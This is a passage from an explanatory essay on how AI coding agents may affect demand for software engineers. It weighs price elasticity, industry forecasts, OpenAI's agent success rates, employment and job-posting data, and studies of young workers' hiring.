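| Elasticity | Programs people want | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 | 45 |
| 1 | 500 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,118 | 224 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, more than half the programmers are out of work. At 1.5, their number more than doubles.

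The figures in the table hold only if engineers do all the work. With an elasticity of 1.5, engineers end up with less work than they started with if non-programmers do more than about 55 percent of it, because the remaining 45 percent of 224 is about 100, the starting level. If AI only halved the price and the labor, the threshold would be about 29 percent.

This puts two of the optimists' arguments in conflict. After the fall in price, the original 100 programs need only 20 programmers. The other 204 programmers write programs that nobody would have paid for before, and optimists expect people to make much of that software for themselves. If amateurs made all of it, only 20 programming jobs would be left. To keep all 100 jobs, programmers would need to do about 40 percent of the new work.

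But even if amateurs make most of the new programs, professionals could still do most of the work. Hindes built his laundry sorter within an hour, while a hospital's record system takes a team years. Amateur programs can also create work for engineers, as when the swimming club volunteer pays someone to check her booking page.

The price of software may also fall less than the labor needed to write it, because agents cost money to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. Suppose the labor in each program falls to a fifth of its old level, but AI bills keep the price at a third. At an elasticity of 1.5, people would then want about 520 programs, which would take 104 programmers instead of 224.

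The real elasticity is hard to know in advance. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, thought demand was more likely to be elastic in the long run, once businesses had time to adapt and develop new products. Downloads from Apple's store have barely grown despite the surge in new apps, so demand for phone apps looks weak so far, but most business software never appears in an app store.

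### The forecasts for 2026

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do. In February, Boris Cherny predicted that the job title "software engineer" would start to disappear that year. Both men work for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, but they had also seen its newest models before the public did.

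The twelve months in Amodei's forecast end in January 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, is a good test of how close the forecast came, because OpenAI's researchers have some of the best agents available and strong reasons to use them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished its research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

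Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, in which a new AI model learns from data. They succeeded only 25 percent of the time at work closer to conventional software engineering, writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

So in October, agents at one of the leading AI companies still needed human help with more than half of the tasks that take a morning. These rates understate how useful agents are, because AI research is harder than much commercial programming and an agent that needs one correction can still save hours. But Amodei's forecast was about AI doing the work, and an engineer who has to step in that often still has a job. His forecast looks more accurate if it refers only to typing code, since Spotify's co-chief executive had said in February that the company's best developers no longer wrote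 any.

When rates double or nearly triple in seven months, a forecast that was wrong in 2026 could become right soon afterward. Udinmwen quoted OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development," but that view describes the present and does not rule out such a change.

Cherny's forecast was about a job title, and titles can disappear while the work continues. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, the economist Bessen (2026) noted that the title "computer programmer" had been declining for decades. Employment of software developers grew over much of that period.

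### Counting programmers

James Bessen, of Boston University, made the best-supported case for the optimists in March. He reported that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He attributed the increase to demand for software growing faster than each developer's output. He calculated that the country's inflation-adjusted software output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew by about 9.3 percent a year, so companies still needed more developers.

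Bessen pointed out that the same thing had happened for decades before AI. Developers got better tools, automated testing and cloud computing, and between 2003 and 2025 their output per person rose by 150 percent, while total output rose even faster. He found it hard to see why another 50 percent improvement would destroy jobs when much larger improvements had created them.

These figures do not show how much of the extra demand came from lower prices. Smartphones and the spread of online business also made companies want more software over those years, and they might have wanted it even at the old prices. The output figures can also miss what amateurs make, since a teacher's free classroom tool has no price.

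Bessen gave an example of how the pattern can end. In the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, and for over a century cheaper cloth sold so well that textile employment grew. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothing and bought little more when prices fell further, so jobs disappeared. The same could happen to programmers if people ran out of uses for new software, or if AI could make it without any human labor. Bessen thought neither was likely soon, because people still had to design products and verify that the software matched the design.

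Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied a broader group they called coders. It included developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators, and made up about 3.7 percent of US workers. Using the government's monthly household survey, they found that the number of coders grew by nearly 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since.

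That slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To check, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff. A bank that cut a tenth of its workforce, for instance, would be expected to cut about a tenth of its coders, and a larger cut would suggest that something had affected coders in particular. Even after this adjustment, coder employment was growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. The occupations least exposed to AI generally showed no such change.

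Crane and Soto roughly estimated a shortfall of about 500,000 coder jobs over three years. Many of the people affected would have found other work, some of it in occupations that now involve more coding, so Crane and Soto did not conclude that AI had eliminated 500,000 jobs. The estimate also depends on whom they counted as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the results lost statistical significance.

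Bessen's figures and theirs are compatible, since a workforce can reach a record size while growing more slowly than it used to. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), a software developer's blog post on the job data, reported official figures showing that employment in the US computer systems design industry, which builds and runs software for clients, fell about 5 percent, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026. The count includes everyone who works in that industry, even accountants and receptionists, but leaves out programmers at banks and hospitals.

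None of these figures amounts to a collapse. The computer scientist Lemire (2026) added in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to about $148,000. His comparison ends before the tools of January 2026 could have had much effect.

### Job postings fell, then partly recovered

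Job postings respond to new conditions faster than employment does. Pallás used an index of US job postings from Indeed. Postings for software developers reached 2.3 times their level just before the pandemic on February 28, 2022, and then fell by roughly 70 percent. More than half of the fall came before ChatGPT existed.

Since then, postings have recovered somewhat. Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab, found in July 2026 that US software postings had risen by almost 15 percent since Claude Code first appeared in February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7 percent. Pallás, using data up to October 9, calculated a rise of 28 percent since May 2025. In Britain, Fortune (2026) reported in August that since January 2025 software postings had risen by 14 percent while total vacancies had fallen by about 10 percent.

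Postings rose in those months, when they should have fallen if agents were quickly replacing engineers. But the recovery began from a low point, and in July US software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, and some of those were also senior roles. Experienced engineers who work with AI therefore had better prospects in 2026 than a year earlier, but the increase did much less for people looking for a first job.

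Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. A company can fill ten positions from one advertisement, or advertise a job it never intends to fill. Pallás cited an estimate by Greenhouse, which makes recruiting software, that such "ghost jobs" made up 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform.

### The youngest workers

The strongest evidence that anyone has lost a job to AI concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

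Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If each category had started with 100 young workers, the exposed jobs would have ended with 89, which is 19 percent less than the 110 in the rest. This is the widely quoted 19 percent gap, which was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment across the sample grew by about 6 percent.

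Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained that employers might prefer this because layoffs are expensive, hurt morale, and drive out the people who know how the company works and can therefore use AI well. An employer that waits for people to leave can reduce its staff by the same amount within a few years. Andrew Duca likewise decided not to hire more engineers for Awaken Tax, and nobody lost a job.

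The 19 percent covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, not just programmers. The gap remained even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and technology firms. For programmers alone, Pallás quoted another Stanford publication, the *AI Index 2026*, which reported that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers grew.

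Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can learn from textbooks than knowledge they gain through practice. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little practical experience. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

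The researchers called their findings descriptive and did not claim that AI had caused the gap. The biggest difficulty in identifying the cause is education. Employment of young people grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference fell to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so anything else that hurt graduates would look like an effect of AI. But if AI itself hurt graduates, the adjustment would hide part of its effect.

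The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that this discrepancy was concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Those sectors are not the main employers of programmers, so the discrepancy may matter less for programmers than for young workers in general.

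### Interest rates and the hiring boom

In 2022, programmers faced rising interest rates as well as changes in AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates on March 16, about two weeks after software job postings peaked, and took its main rate from almost zero to over 5 percent in about a year and a half. Pallás argued that software is especially sensitive to interest rates because a company pays engineers now for a product that may not earn anything for years. When borrowing is nearly free, the company can afford to wait, but at 5 percent it may cancel the project.

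Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, employment in the industries that rely most on coders was about where it would have been if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Some of the slowdown may therefore have been a return to normal.

A tax change also made developers more expensive. From 2022, US companies had to deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of all at once. Congress reversed the rule in July 2025, around the time postings started to recover. Pallás found no serious study of the rule's effect on hiring, so there isn't enough evidence to credit the recovery to the Jevons paradox alone.

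These explanations fit the first part of the decline better than AI does. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a research summary from a Stanford economic policy institute, noted that AI models could do little in 2022 and that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. Crane and Soto likewise found that the gap between actual and expected coder employment widened significantly only in mid-2024, although a formal statistical test placed the break in June 2022.

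Interest rates explain less of what came later. The gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation was to rates, the 18-point difference hardly changed. AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 onward, when the tools were good enough to affect how many people a company needed. Even then, employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace workers, before it had made anyone more productive.

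Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. According to SIEPR, many employers blamed AI for job cuts in 2026, but some seemed to be freeing up cash for AI investments or undoing their pandemic hiring. Among all workers, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

### Whether amateurs took any of the work

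None of these studies separates the effect of non-programmers building software from the effect of engineers becoming more productive. Crane and Soto wrote that people in other occupations might start to do coding tasks with AI, but they did not measure whether this happened. If a company needs one fewer engineer, its payroll records look the same whether the remaining engineers became faster or a product manager built the app.

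The timing suggests that amateurs had little to do with most of the slowdown. The shortfall in coder employment had widened by mid-2024, before Claude Code existed, and the gap for young workers had reached 15 percent by July 2025, when few non-programmers had heard of Claude Code. Non-programmers could already get simple scripts from ChatGPT, but with much more effort. After January 2026, when many more of them began using coding agents, Indeed's measure of demand for software developers rose. Amateurs may still have taken some work, since demand might have risen more without them. Crane and Soto published their study too early to show any effect from the surge in amateur use.

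A future study could compare companies whose accountants and salespeople build their own tools with companies whose staff do not. But companies that adopt AI may differ in other ways. For example, SIEPR cited a finding that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, but these firms may have been growing already.

Such a study would also miss any job lost at a software vendor because a customer used an employee's homemade tool instead of buying software, as some organizations in the McKinsey survey may have done. The wallpaper seller's calculator would not appear in either company's records, because she had never been able to justify paying a programmer to make it.
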